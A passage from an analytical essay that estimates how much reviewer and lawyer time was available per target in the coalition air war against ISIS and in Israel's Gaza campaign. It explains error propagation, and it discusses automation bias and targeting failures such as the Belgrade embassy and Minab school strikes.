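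Marine Corps Times' *Coalition aircraft launched almost 35,000 strikes on ISIS targets over six years* gives 34,917 strikes up to September 2020. The average over the whole campaign is about 16 a day, which hides the peak.

### What the coalition counted

CENTCOM's daily press release *August 26* (2016) defines a strike as "one or more kinetic events that occur in roughly the same geographic location" and together produce a single effect. One strike can therefore be a single aircraft dropping one bomb on a lone vehicle or several aircraft dropping dozens of bombs on a compound. The definition excludes artillery that supports advancing troops or responds to enemy fire, so the published totals leave out any targets that reviewers checked for that artillery.

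The target totals count the objects hit. The January 2015 total of 3,222, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CENTCOM Releases Details on OIR Targets*, includes 58 tanks, 184 Humvees, 980 barracks and other buildings, and 14 boats. Military Times (2015) reported that total as the number of strikes, almost double the true number of 1,676.

A strike can destroy many more objects than the number of targeting decisions behind it. According to Iraq Business News' *Inherent Resolve Strikes Target ISIS in Syria, Iraq*, a single strike near Mosul in July 2017 destroyed 28 fighting positions, 11 machine guns, a bomb and a workshop for vehicle bombs. If reviewers had spent 30 minutes on that strike, dividing by the 41 objects would give 44 seconds for each. Counting the strike as one decision could be just as wrong, because the coalition's two strikes in Iraq that day consisted of 46 "engagements",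 and reviewers may have checked each of those separately.

Neither count includes requests that reviewers turned down. Smith reports that in the first three weeks American aircraft flew 949 combat sorties and used weapons on only 100 of them. Many of the other crews presumably found nothing to attack, but headquarters may have refused some of them permission to strike.

### Who could approve a strike

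At first, the commander of CENTCOM decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition later gave this decision to the commander of its task force for Iraq and Syria, or his deputy.

Authority over targets in general moved further down the chain of command. Much of the work took place in strike cells, operations rooms that directed air attacks in support of local ground forces. Hayworth (2023) recounts in *Operation Inherent Resolve* that the first was at Baghdad's airport and others followed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Sean MacFarland, then the task force's commander, passed the authority to one-star generals who oversaw the cells in Baghdad and Erbil. About a year later his successor, Stephen Townsend, passed it to colonels in the cells, which for the first time provided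 enough approvers to cover the whole day and night.

With a colonel always on duty, a request that arrived at 3 a.m. no longer had to wait for a general. The hours available for approval also grew. If one general in each of the two cells had been available for 12 hours a day, they would have had 39 minutes per target at 37 targets a day. Colonels on duty around the clock in both cells would have had 78 minutes per target, assuming they did nothing else.

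Other people also had to approve strikes. The Department of Defense's undated release *Operation Inherent Resolve Airstrikes Continue in Syria, Iraq* lists 12 strikes in Iraq in one day and notes that the Iraqi defence ministry had approved them. It mentions no approval for the three strikes in Syria.

More people worked on planned targets. The U.S. Army's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* describes a team at the coalition's land headquarters in Iraq that used intelligence on a possible target to build a packet establishing that it was a valid military target. CENTCOM's copy of the article adds that one member examined all the reporting and judged whether to strike, and another briefed the commanding general. The target then went to the strike cell in Baghdad or Erbil, so an estimate based on the strike cell alone would leave out the earlier work.

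Planned targets were a small part of the campaign, however. Smith reports that dynamic targeting accounted for 85 percent of strikes, and that there was no deliberate campaign for more than a year. Strikes averaged 20 a day up to July 2016, so the other 15 percent would be three a day. General Charles Brown took over the air command in June 2015 and gave deliberate targeting priority. Analysts at an air base in South Carolina and in other units outside the region then helped to develop targets such as oil facilities and stores of cash. Their hours should count towards those targets, but not towards dynamic ones, such as a vehicle that a drone crew spotted ten minutes before the strike.

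### One lawyer on the floor

Lawyers are harder to count than approvers, because no figure for the number of lawyers in the strike cells seems to be public. Jennifer O'Connor, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a speech at New York University that lawyers took an active part throughout both deliberate targeting and "rapid-fire" dynamic targeting (O’Connor, in *Applying the Law of Targeting to the Modern Battlefield*).

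*Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*, an undated Air Force feature by Kurle, provides the closest thing to a headcount for the air operations centre for the Middle East. It describes a team of four lawyers. Their chief, a colonel, was on call around the clock, and the other three worked on the operations floor, which always had at least one lawyer present. The feature mentions battles only in Afghanistan and Iraq and does not refer to Syria or the Islamic State, so it probably predates the 2014 campaign. The team may have been larger by then.

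If we take the single desk at face value, one lawyer is available for 1,440 minutes a day, which allows about 39 minutes for each of the 37 daily targets.

The estimate depends considerably on the period chosen and on whether one counts strikes or targets. The desk would have had 68 minutes per target at the pace of the first five months, and 34 minutes at the pace of the 16 months to July 2016. If the coalition did hit 87 targets a day in the late summer of 2016, the figure falls to 17 minutes. Counting strikes instead of targets raises the average for the first two years to 73 minutes.

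The larger problem is that the desk's staffing and the target count do not cover the same work. The strike cells handled many requests themselves, and some lawyers worked for other headquarters. In Lawfare, a former Navy lawyer describes advising special operations task forces in the CENTCOM region between 2006 and 2016, including a strike cell. If the lawyer in the air operations centre saw only a third of the 37 targets, each of those could have received almost two hours of review.

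But the desk also had other work, which left less time for each review. It covered Afghanistan, where American aircraft were still flying under the same centre's direction. Kurle's lawyers also prepared training material for aircrews and for the controllers who direct air attacks from the ground. If this other work took half the day, the 39 minutes would fall to about 19.

These corrections could cancel out, but only by chance. A lawyer who reviewed a third of the targets and had half of each day to do it would have had 58 minutes per target, while one who reviewed all of them in a quarter of each day would have had less than ten.

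### Ten requests in an hour

Even with the right headcount and the right targets, a daily average would be a poor guide to the busiest hours. Suppose ten requests reach the lawyer within one hour, all from troops under fire. If none can wait, each gets six minutes. The other 27 requests might be spread over the remaining 23 hours, with up to 51 minutes for each. The average for the day is still 39 minutes, although ten of the 37 targets got only six.

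The lawyer could still take 15 minutes for each review. If all ten requests arrived at once, the last answer would come after two and a half hours, and the average wait would be 82 minutes. By then the fighting might be over, or the enemy might have moved in among civilians. In practice a commander would probably put the most urgent requests first, call in another lawyer, or decide some cases without a full legal review.

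If requests arrived independently at an average of 37 a day, ten or more would arrive in the same hour about once in 22 years, according to the Poisson distribution (the standard model for random arrivals). Four or more would still arrive in about one hour in 14, leaving the lawyer 15 minutes or less for each.

Battles produce strike requests in groups, so real requests are not independent. The Wilson Center's *Airstrike Trends* (2016) reports that 282 of the coalition's 359 strikes in Syria in July 2016, about nine a day, fell on the city of Manbij. Airwars notes that the coalition reported dropping 500 munitions in one day during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. At the 2016 ratio of 4.1 bombs per strike, this would be about 120 strikes. Even if they arrived evenly through the day and night, this would leave 12 minutes of one lawyer's time for each.

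Extra staff increase the review time per target only if they can share the requests. Five lawyers could split the ten requests evenly and have 30 minutes for each. But if all ten came from the same front and only one cell was watching it, that cell's lawyer would have six minutes per target while the other four might have nothing to do. A coalition-wide total of staff hours would wrongly count their idle time as available for review.

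A burst of ten requests may also need less review than ten unrelated ones. If all ten concern the same row of fortified houses, the lawyer can establish once who holds the row, where civilians were last seen and which rules apply. Spending 20 minutes on these common facts and four on each house would take an hour. Dividing that hour by ten gives six minutes per house, although the lawyer spent 24 minutes on questions relevant to each one. This saving depends on the houses being alike, and a lawyer who assumes they are may miss that one shelters a family.

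### The strikes of February 2024

On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked 85 targets in Iraq and Syria linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied militias, in retaliation for a deadly drone attack on American troops in Jordan five days earlier. Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven helped narrow down the targets. One can calculate a review time per target for these strikes, but the result has little meaning.

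If 100 people had each spent eight hours reviewing the 85 targets on the day of the strikes, they would have had more than nine person-hours per target. Working at the same rate over the five days after the drone attack, they would have had 47. A single lawyer's desk staffed for all 24 hours of the day of the strikes would have had 17 minutes per target. These staffing levels are assumed, and because the militias were familiar opponents, some of the target folders may have been years old.

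The United States chose the date of this attack and the number of targets. If the review had taken longer than expected, commanders could have postponed the attack or struck 60 targets instead of 85. The number of targets therefore put little pressure on the reviewers, though the wish to retaliate quickly may have. In a long campaign, by contrast, new targets keep arriving and a small staff can fall behind.

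Maven's role in narrowing down targets adds another unknown, because staff must have begun with a longer list. If that list had 500 entries and people looked at every one, the 47 hours would fall to eight hours per entry. If the software discarded most of the entries before anybody saw them, staff would have had more time for each of the rest, but nobody would have checked what it discarded.

### Comparing the coalition with Israel in Gaza

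Israel reported striking an average of 440 targets a day in Gaza from 7 October to 1 November 2023, about 12 times the coalition's average up to July 2016. With equal staff, reviewers could have spent only about a twelfth as long on each target in Gaza. A single lawyer's desk would have had just over three minutes per target, compared with 39 minutes at the coalition's rate.

The two armies did not have equal staff, though, and the published figures for their lawyers measure different things. The Gaza estimate of 3.7 hours per target is based on up to 136 lawyers across the whole Israeli military, while the coalition estimate of 39 minutes is based on one desk in one headquarters. There is no good reason to believe that Israeli lawyers had more than five times as long for each target, as a direct comparison would imply. With 136 lawyers on the same terms, the coalition would have had 44 hours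 per target.

Because of its higher volume, Israel would have needed about 12 times as many staff hours per day of war as the coalition to give each target the same attention, unless it had done part of the work beforehand. Israel had done some of it, since many of its first targets came from its target bank. According to Smith, the coalition started with no validated targets against the Islamic State, so nearly all its review took place during the campaign.

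The targets also differed from those in Gaza. Buildings made up 6,545 of the 26,374 targets on the Pentagon's list, or about nine a day. Many of the others were vehicles, weapons and fighting positions. If Gaza's list had more apartment buildings, which take longer to check, spending the same time on each target would have meant a less thorough review there.

Israel's pace in Gaza fell to about 47 targets a day in mid-2024 and was about 56 in 2025, not far above the coalition's 42 a day between March 2015 and July 2016.

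## How wide the error bars are

An estimate of review time multiplies and divides several uncertain numbers, so it is usually less certain than any one of them. Suppose an estimate of 48 minutes per target rests on five inputs, and the true value of each could be anywhere from half to double the figure used. If all five errors pushed the answer the same way, it would be wrong by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and the true figure could be as low as 90 seconds or more than 25 hours. Independent errors usually cancel in part, so the typical combined factor is about 4.7, which gives a range from 10 minutes to just under four hours.

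### Why logarithms help

The factor of 4.7 assumes that the error in each of the five inputs either doubles or halves the estimate. If all five errors go in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 32. If the direction of each error is random, they tend to partly cancel, and the typical total error, counted in doublings, grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of five is about 2.24, and 2.24 doublings make a factor of 4.7.

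A number of doublings is a logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is why the errors can be treated as steps along a line. For independent inputs with different uncertainty factors, f₁, f₂ and so on, the rule is:

combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))

The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), gives a similar rule for products and notes that taking logarithms makes them exactly linear. Dividing by an uncertain number widens the range as much as multiplying by it, so a target count that could be wrong by a factor of two adds as much uncertainty as a headcount that could be wrong by the same factor.

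Logarithms also prevent impossible answers such as "48 minutes, plus or minus an hour," which would include negative review times. *Why do we need the uncertainty factor?* (Ramsey, 2019), a brief for analytical chemists, recommends multiplying and dividing by a factor, instead of adding and subtracting, when the uncertainty is above about 20 percent. In Ramsey's example, a soil sample with 300 milligrams of lead per kilogram and an uncertainty factor of 2.62 has a range of 115 to 784 milligrams per kilogram.

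Because the rule adds squares, the least certain input dominates. If four inputs are each known to within a factor of 1.2 and the fifth only to within a factor of 4, the combined factor is 4.2. Knowing the first four exactly would reduce it only to 4.

### The Gaza lawyers, with ranges

The estimate of 3.7 hours for each target struck in Gaza up to 1 November 2023 assumed that all 136 Israeli military lawyers did nothing but review targets. A more realistic estimate would need the share of the lawyers who reviewed targets and the share of their working day they spent on it, neither of which is public. The lawyers' other duties, such as advising on evacuations and detention, suggest that both shares were well below 100 percent. The target count comes from the IDF's announcement that Israel had struck more than 11,000 targets (IDF, 2023).

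| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 136 | The Jerusalem Post: about three dozen full-time, over 100 reservists |
| Share who reviewed targets | 10–60% | Assumption |
| Working day | 12 hours | Assumption |
| Share of the day spent reviewing | 25–80% | Assumption |
| Targets a day | 440 | IDF: 11,000 targets, divided by 25 days |

At the low end, about 14 lawyers spend three hours a day reviewing targets, which allows about 6 minutes per target. At the high end, about 82 lawyers spend nine and a half hours a day, which allows 107 minutes per target, or 19 times the low estimate.

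The ends of the range, 6 and 107 minutes, each require two extreme assumptions to be true at once. Combining the errors as independent gives a narrower range of about 8 to 71 minutes, around a middle value of 24. The middle value is the geometric mean of 6 and 107, so it is the same factor away from each.

The share of lawyers who reviewed targets matters most, because it varies sixfold, while the share of the day varies by a factor of 3.2. If the Israeli military disclosed how many lawyers reviewed targets, the 19-fold range would shrink to 3.2-fold. With 34 reviewers, for example, the estimate would be between 14 and 45 minutes per target. Disclosing the share of the day instead would leave a sixfold range. The most useful disclosure would be the total hours that lawyers spent on targets, since it would replace both guesses.

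A better target count would hardly narrow the error bars. Airwars puts the pace at 478 a day instead of 440. *Israel Has Struck More Than 15,000 Terror Targets in First Month* (Lappin, 2023) gives a total for 11 November that works out to about 430 a day. Adding an uncertainty of this size to the other two raises the combined factor only from 2.91 to 2.92.

The true average could lie outside 6 to 107 minutes, because the table treats some uncertain quantities as fixed. If, on average, only half of the reservists had arrived during those weeks, there would have been 86 lawyers, and the range would be 3.5 to 68 minutes. Elliott cites Mimran's claim that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets proposed by software. If they rejected one in five, both ends of the original range would be a fifth lower. Any legal work done before the war would raise both ends.

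### What a simulation adds

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the review time per target, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting distribution shows how often the estimate falls below any given number of minutes.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading a single best guess can be. Its toy example estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the middle values gives each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilisation. That implies 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars and makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. But when the factors were drawn at random, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time, because some draws included several very small values. The paper also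 criticises multiplying carefully measured astronomical numbers by guesses. The Gaza calculation has the same weakness, since it multiplies a published headcount by two invented shares.

Suppose a simulation of that sum draws each share evenly from its range, so that a 15 percent share of lawyers is as likely as 55 percent. Nine in ten answers fall between 12 and 82 minutes, and 37 percent of all answers are below half an hour. If the simulation draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the share of lawyers is as likely to be between 10 and 20 percent as between 30 and 60, nine in ten answers fall between 9 and 68 minutes, and 62 percent of all answers are below half an hour. Both methods use the same evidence and ranges, and nothing public shows which is better.

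According to a 2008 supplement to the measurement guide, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), these distributions express a degree of belief about a quantity. The 37 percent is therefore the degree of belief that lawyers averaged less than half an hour per target, not the share of days on which they did.

A simulation is most useful when the inputs have lopsided distributions or depend on one another. If each input's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a simulation is unnecessary, because *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives formulas that need only a desk calculator.

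### Errors that move together

The square-root rule works because independent errors partly cancel. JCGM gives an example in which they don't. Ten resistors are calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. If their errors were independent, the uncertainty of all ten connected in series would be 0.32 ohm. But an error in the standard shifts all ten in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 ohm.

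The errors in the two guessed shares in the Gaza calculation could also have a common cause, which is how "review" is defined. Someone who defines it narrowly, as giving a formal opinion on a proposed target, will count fewer lawyers as reviewers and fewer of their hours as reviewing, while a broad definition raises both counts. If so, the errors add up in full, and the range goes back to 6 to 107 minutes.

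The two shares could also offset each other, since the military may have assigned a few lawyers to targets nearly full-time or spread the work thinly over many. Lawyers would have had 18 minutes per target if 10 percent of them spent 80 percent of the day on targets, and 33 minutes if 60 percent of them spent a quarter of the day. If those were the only two possibilities, the uncertainty would be less than a factor of two. A simulation can represent such a link only if the person who sets it up knows or assumes how the shares are related.

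Errors shared by two estimates can cancel out when the estimates are compared. The Washington Examiner's *Attorneys at War*, an openly admiring account by a reporter who spent two weeks with Israel's military lawyers, describes the 50-day Gaza war of 2014. The army prepared and used more than 4,000 "target cards" for planned strikes. A lawyer had to approve each card, and the department had "20 or so" lawyers. Working 12-hour days, they would have had up to three hours per card, compared with 3.7 hours per target in October 2023. If the same shares of lawyers and of their time went to targets in both wars, time per target was about 24 percent higher in 2023, whatever those shares were.

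This comparison is still uncertain, because the "20 or so" probably leaves out reservists, who, according to Articles of War, join the department in wartime. If the department had 40 lawyers in 2014, the time per target would have fallen by 38 percent by 2023 instead. The cards also cover only planned strikes, while the 2023 total includes attacks that ground troops called in.

### Ceilings

Setting both shares to 100 percent gives a ceiling without guessing either one. For the Gaza lawyers, the ceiling is 223 minutes per target. The true average for wartime legal review must be lower unless the headcount is too low, the lawyers worked more than 12 hours a day, or many targets needed no wartime review.

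A ceiling on review time can rule out careful review only when it is lower than the time careful review takes. If two lawyers each work 12 hours on a day when 480 new targets appear, they have at most three minutes per target on average. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, they cannot have read every file properly.

Even if the average time per target was too short for reviewers to read every file, they could have read some. The largest share of targets that could have received a given minimum time is the average time divided by that minimum. If the average was three minutes, at most 30 percent of targets could have received ten minutes or more. At the low end of the Gaza range, lawyers could have spent an hour on at most one target in 11.

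A low ceiling is strongest as evidence when the targets did not come from a target bank and the whole reviewing team is known.

A high ceiling is consistent with careful review but doesn't show that it took place. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that large target volumes "jeopardize the possibility for careful review". That may well be right, but the Gaza ceiling doesn't show that volume alone made careful legal review impossible. For the first 100 hours, when the air force struck 3,600 targets, the ceiling is 113 minutes per target. It drops to 30 minutes if only the 36 full-time lawyers were available, so evidence that the reservists arrived late would greatly strengthen the case that volume prevented careful review.

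### Working backwards from a minimum

Instead of asking how much time each target could have received, one can choose a minimum time and ask how many reviewers it would require:

reviewers needed = (targets per day × minimum hours per target) ÷ hours each reviewer spends reviewing per day

Spending an hour on each of 440 targets takes 440 hours of work a day, which requires about 37 lawyers each working 12 hours on nothing else. The table rounds up to whole people.

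| Minimum per target | Lawyers needed, full 12 hours on review | Lawyers needed, half the day on review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 19 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 37 | 74 |
| 3 hours | 110 | 220 |

This form is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the uncertain share of lawyers. People who disagree about the Israeli army can agree that an hour per target needed 37 full-time reviewers, even if they dispute whether the army could spare them. Thirty-seven is slightly more than the whole full-time department and about a quarter of the 136. A critic could say that an apartment block needs at least three hours. If all 440 targets were apartment blocks, the table shows that this would have taken most of the lawyers Israel had.

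The same calculation can test other people's guesses. If ten lawyers are reviewing at any moment, as Elliott guesses, they provide 240 hours of review a day. At 440 targets a day, that is enough for half an hour per target but not an hour.

These numbers are for a steady flow of work. If targets arrive in bursts, as strike requests did in Iraq and Syria, meeting the minimum without delays takes more people.

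### What an average hides

An average review time of 30 minutes could mean that every target received half an hour, or that nine targets in ten received one minute and the tenth received 291 minutes, nearly five hours. Ten targets take 300 minutes in both cases, but in the second case the median, the time that the middle target receives, is one minute.

Some unevenness in review time is sensible, because giving a tunnel shaft as much time as an occupied building would be a poor use of lawyers. The army's announcement of 1 November describes troops calling in fire on a vehicle that was carrying anti-tank missiles towards them, and a strike on fighters in a multi-storey building near a school and a medical centre. Each may count as one target in the total. An Israeli legal official told The Jerusalem Post that a single tunnel shaft or anti-tank position could also be a meaningful target in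 this war, though the army might have ignored it in earlier rounds of fighting.

The risk is that the hard cases don't get the extra time. The same average would result if lawyers spent five hours on a politically sensitive target and one minute on each of nine family homes. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need review times for each kind of target, or at least the share of targets reviewed for less than some minimum time.

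An average cannot refute testimony about short checks, such as the Israeli officer's account of 20-second checks. Even if reviews averaged an hour across all targets, he may have handled cases that received far less time. His testimony also would not show that the average was short.

### How to report an estimate

A published estimate should start with the claim it tests, because the claim determines which form of the sum to use. The reverse sum tests whether lawyers could have given every target an hour, and the ceiling tests whether they could have reviewed every target at all. The range from 6 to 107 minutes estimates how much time was plausibly available per target on average, and it relies on guesswork the most of the three.

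The estimate should also list every input with its source and mark which inputs are assumptions, so that readers can replace a share they find implausible and redo the calculation. It should give the range before any middle value, and explain whether the ends of the range come from combining the inputs' extreme values or from a simulation. If the ends come from a simulation, it should also describe how the inputs were drawn and whether they were treated as independent.

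Rounding should match the uncertainty. OIML advises that one or perhaps two significant digits are usually enough for an uncertainty. An estimate of "106.8 minutes" would be more precise than any input supports.

A short report on the Gaza lawyers might read:

From 7 October to 1 November 2023, Israeli military lawyers could have spent an average of roughly 6 to 110 minutes on each target struck in Gaza. This assumes 136 lawyers on 12-hour days and 440 targets a day, with 10 to 60 percent of the lawyers reviewing targets for 25 to 80 percent of the day. No source gives either share. If all 136 lawyers had done nothing else, the average would have been about 3.7 hours. An hour per target would have required about 37 lawyers working only on targets. The number of targets alone therefore does not show that lawyers could not have reviewed each one. The estimate excludes analysts' time and any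 review before the war, and it does not show how long lawyers spent on any particular target.

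## What minutes per target say about the quality of review

Critics of fast bombing campaigns often infer from the number of targets that reviewers had too little time to check each one properly, and conclude that no real review can have taken place. Noah Sylvia makes a more cautious version of this argument in his RUSI commentary on Gaza. Given how many air strikes Israel carried out, especially early in the war, he thinks it unlikely that a military lawyer rigorously examined every one. He suggests that legal advice may sometimes have been only a "yes" or "no" on whether the predicted deaths fell within an accepted limit.

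An upper limit on the time available can show that reviewers could not have read every file. The quality of a short review depends on what the reviewers had to find out, what evidence they had and how many errors they caught.

### Replies to the argument

Armies reply that several people share the review. The American officer who estimated that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven may have been the last of several people to look at each one. This is a good objection to any estimate that covers a single stage, but extra reviewers help only if they can catch one another's mistakes. If three reviewers each miss a certain error one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but they will probably all miss it if they rely on the same wrong map.

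Software also removes clerical work. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven, said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, according to *Kill Chain*. At that rate, an hour-long review would include 12 minutes of analysis. Cutting the review to five minutes would remove more than half of that analysis time, even if software did all the mundane tasks. AI tools now also perform or assist with work that was never clerical, including identifying objects and people and estimating harm to civilians, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*.

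Simple targets need little review time, but someone first has to decide which targets are simple, usually from the file. In Minab, the file described a fixed military site that had been on record for years. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A rule that gave simple targets less time would probably have given this one very little.

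The last reply is that the law requires only what was feasible. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* examines how this applies to Israel's method of estimating how many civilians were in a building in Gaza. The army divided the territory into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents had left. It then assumed every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If half of a sector's residents had gone, it counted a building that normally housed ten people as holding five. Officers very rarely used other intelligence to check who was inside at the time of a strike.

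A reviewer could study that figure of five for an hour without learning that 20 relatives had taken shelter in the building. A few minutes of drone footage might have revealed them, and Just Security argues that Israel could watch any building in Gaza within minutes or seconds. The army might answer that it had no feasible way to get better information in the first weeks. Just Security accepts that this could be true in many cases, but not that it justifies skipping the check as a general practice. On this reading, minutes per target are only indirect evidence of whether reviewers did what the law requires.

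### What happens when experts work faster

Evidence on speed is better in medicine than in war, because researchers can compare a doctor's reading of a scan with a known answer. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10 percent to 26.6 percent.

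However, people can find a good deal even at a glance. In *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search*, Kundel and Nodine (1975) showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second. The radiologists recognised 70 percent of the abnormal findings, compared with 97 percent with unlimited time, so nearly all the viewing time went into finding the additional 27 percent.

These results apply best to analysts who search drone or satellite images. They apply less well to a lawyer weighing civilian harm, or to anyone whose file lacks the fact that matters. The radiologists could find the answer in the image if they looked long enough. They also had a normal speed to compare with, but no army has published one for target review. The officer who used Maven estimated that he worked 2.7 times as fast as without it. If the software only saved him from switching between systems, he may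 have missed no more errors than before.

More recent military experiments have mostly measured other things. In the U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025, software proposed ways to attack targets. Major General Robert Claude said the software took seconds, compared with about 16 minutes for human teams, but that some of its plans were not workable. The experiment tested planning, so it doesn't show whether people would notice that a target was really a school. But faster planning also creates more work for the people checking the plans. If the software offered ten plans and officers still had 16 minutes, they would have 96 seconds to check each one for flaws.

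### Accepting a machine's advice

Reviewers may also defer to the software even when they have enough time. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this with more than 500 people. Participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols for enemies or civilians, then had to remember which symbol went with one of the images and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their decision. The robot disagreed at random, but participants deferred to it in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

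Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time alone and gives way to an adviser in 60 percent of disagreements. When an adviser who answers at random disagrees, that person is right only 46 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), worse than tossing a coin.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for a trained reviewer. Its participants could not look again, whereas an analyst can ask for another image. Real systems also do better than chance. RUSI cites +972's reporting that Lavender misidentified about 10 percent of people and that the Israeli army tolerated this. A reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time alone would make fewer mistakes by always accepting the advice of a program that is right 90 percent of the time.

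A reviewer who always accepts the program's advice removes none of its errors. On a list of 37,000 names, an error rate of 10 percent means 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Israeli officer described taking about 20 seconds to check only that each person was male. That check can remove women from the list but not men the program wrongly marked, even if reviewers spend 20 minutes on it.

Knowledge of AI seems to affect how far people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from software or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. Trained officers may therefore defer to a machine less often than the volunteers in the robot experiments did, but neither study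 tested officers with real target files.

A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken attack, because somebody has to find out who is in the detected vehicle. In 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. According to Shabibi (2026) in *Maven's dawn*, the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim.

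### The British-led shifts of 2003

The cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq offers a rough comparison of slower and faster review. According to John Fyfe's study, which *Kill Chain* summarises, British officers led some of the shifts and reconsidered the risks before approving an attack, while American leaders proceeded at full speed. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant collateral damage.

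This is weak evidence that the extra time prevented mistakes. The British officers worked under tighter rules of engagement, so they may have refused the riskiest attacks. Nobody assigned attacks to shifts at random, and the British may have had quieter hours or easier targets. *Kill Chain* does not give the number of attacks for either group or the rate of incidents for the American-led shifts.

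A record of no incidents is also weak evidence of a low incident rate if there were few attacks. If British officers approved 50 attacks, a true incident rate as high as 6 percent could still plausibly produce no incidents. If they approved 280, a third of the 842 urgent missions that the U.S. Air Force counted, the highest plausible rate would be about 1 percent.

Strict rules can make review slow. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that planners who worked on Syria in 2015 had said approving a target could take more than 45 days, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. If few civilians died in those attacks, the main reason would be the rule, since waiting 45 days under a looser rule would not by itself make a strike safer.

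### When every review relies on the same mistake

During the Kosovo war in May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav government agency, the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement. *Kill Chain* recounts the error, drawing on a book by Jon Lindsay, a naval intelligence officer in that war. Analysts had the agency's street address but no coordinates. They worked out a location from three outdated maps and chose the embassy, 440 metres from the right building. China had recently moved its embassy there. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's facilities database did not include it.

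Several reviews failed to catch the mistake because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting, in which supporting documents accumulate and look like many separate confirmations. Each new review added to the staff time spent on the target but hardly improved the chance of finding the error. On the night of the attack, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. Someone there asked specifically about collateral damage, and the analyst could not name a concern. The analyst might have revealed more if asked whether this was the right building.

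At Minab, the mistake was also in records that many people used. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence went up between the school and the Revolutionary Guards base between 2013 and 2016. The site later had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding, when it reached CENTCOM, still labelled the building a military target. The attack killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026).

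The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the target database. Reviewers examined the site several times without correcting the entry. If five people had each spent an hour on the school's file, the total would have exceeded the 3.7-hour ceiling for Israeli lawyers in Gaza, but they might still have approved the target.

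A brief check against outside sources could have worked better. Semafor, citing Reuters, notes that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a 2018 satellite image already showed the playground markings.

Haste may still have contributed. Three sources told CNN that the software for developing targets displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If re-verifying a target took 20 minutes, checking all of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 333 staff hours, or an afternoon for a hundred people. The operation followed months of planning, so there was probably time to do this before the war, even if there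 wasn't in the final days.

Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence on the site, and it didn't. Erfan, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, writes that Maven had helped cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. After the attack, the company added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Before then, some staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

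No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either. ProPublica reports that CENTCOM's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and that CENTCOM later refilled a handful of posts. Those refilled posts may be why an official told The Economist that the team was at a third of its earlier size.

Lawfare blames a deeply flawed target-selection process rather than AI, and RUSI calls Minab a human error caused by faulty historical data. Much of what is public comes from unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not released its investigation.

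### Rejection rates

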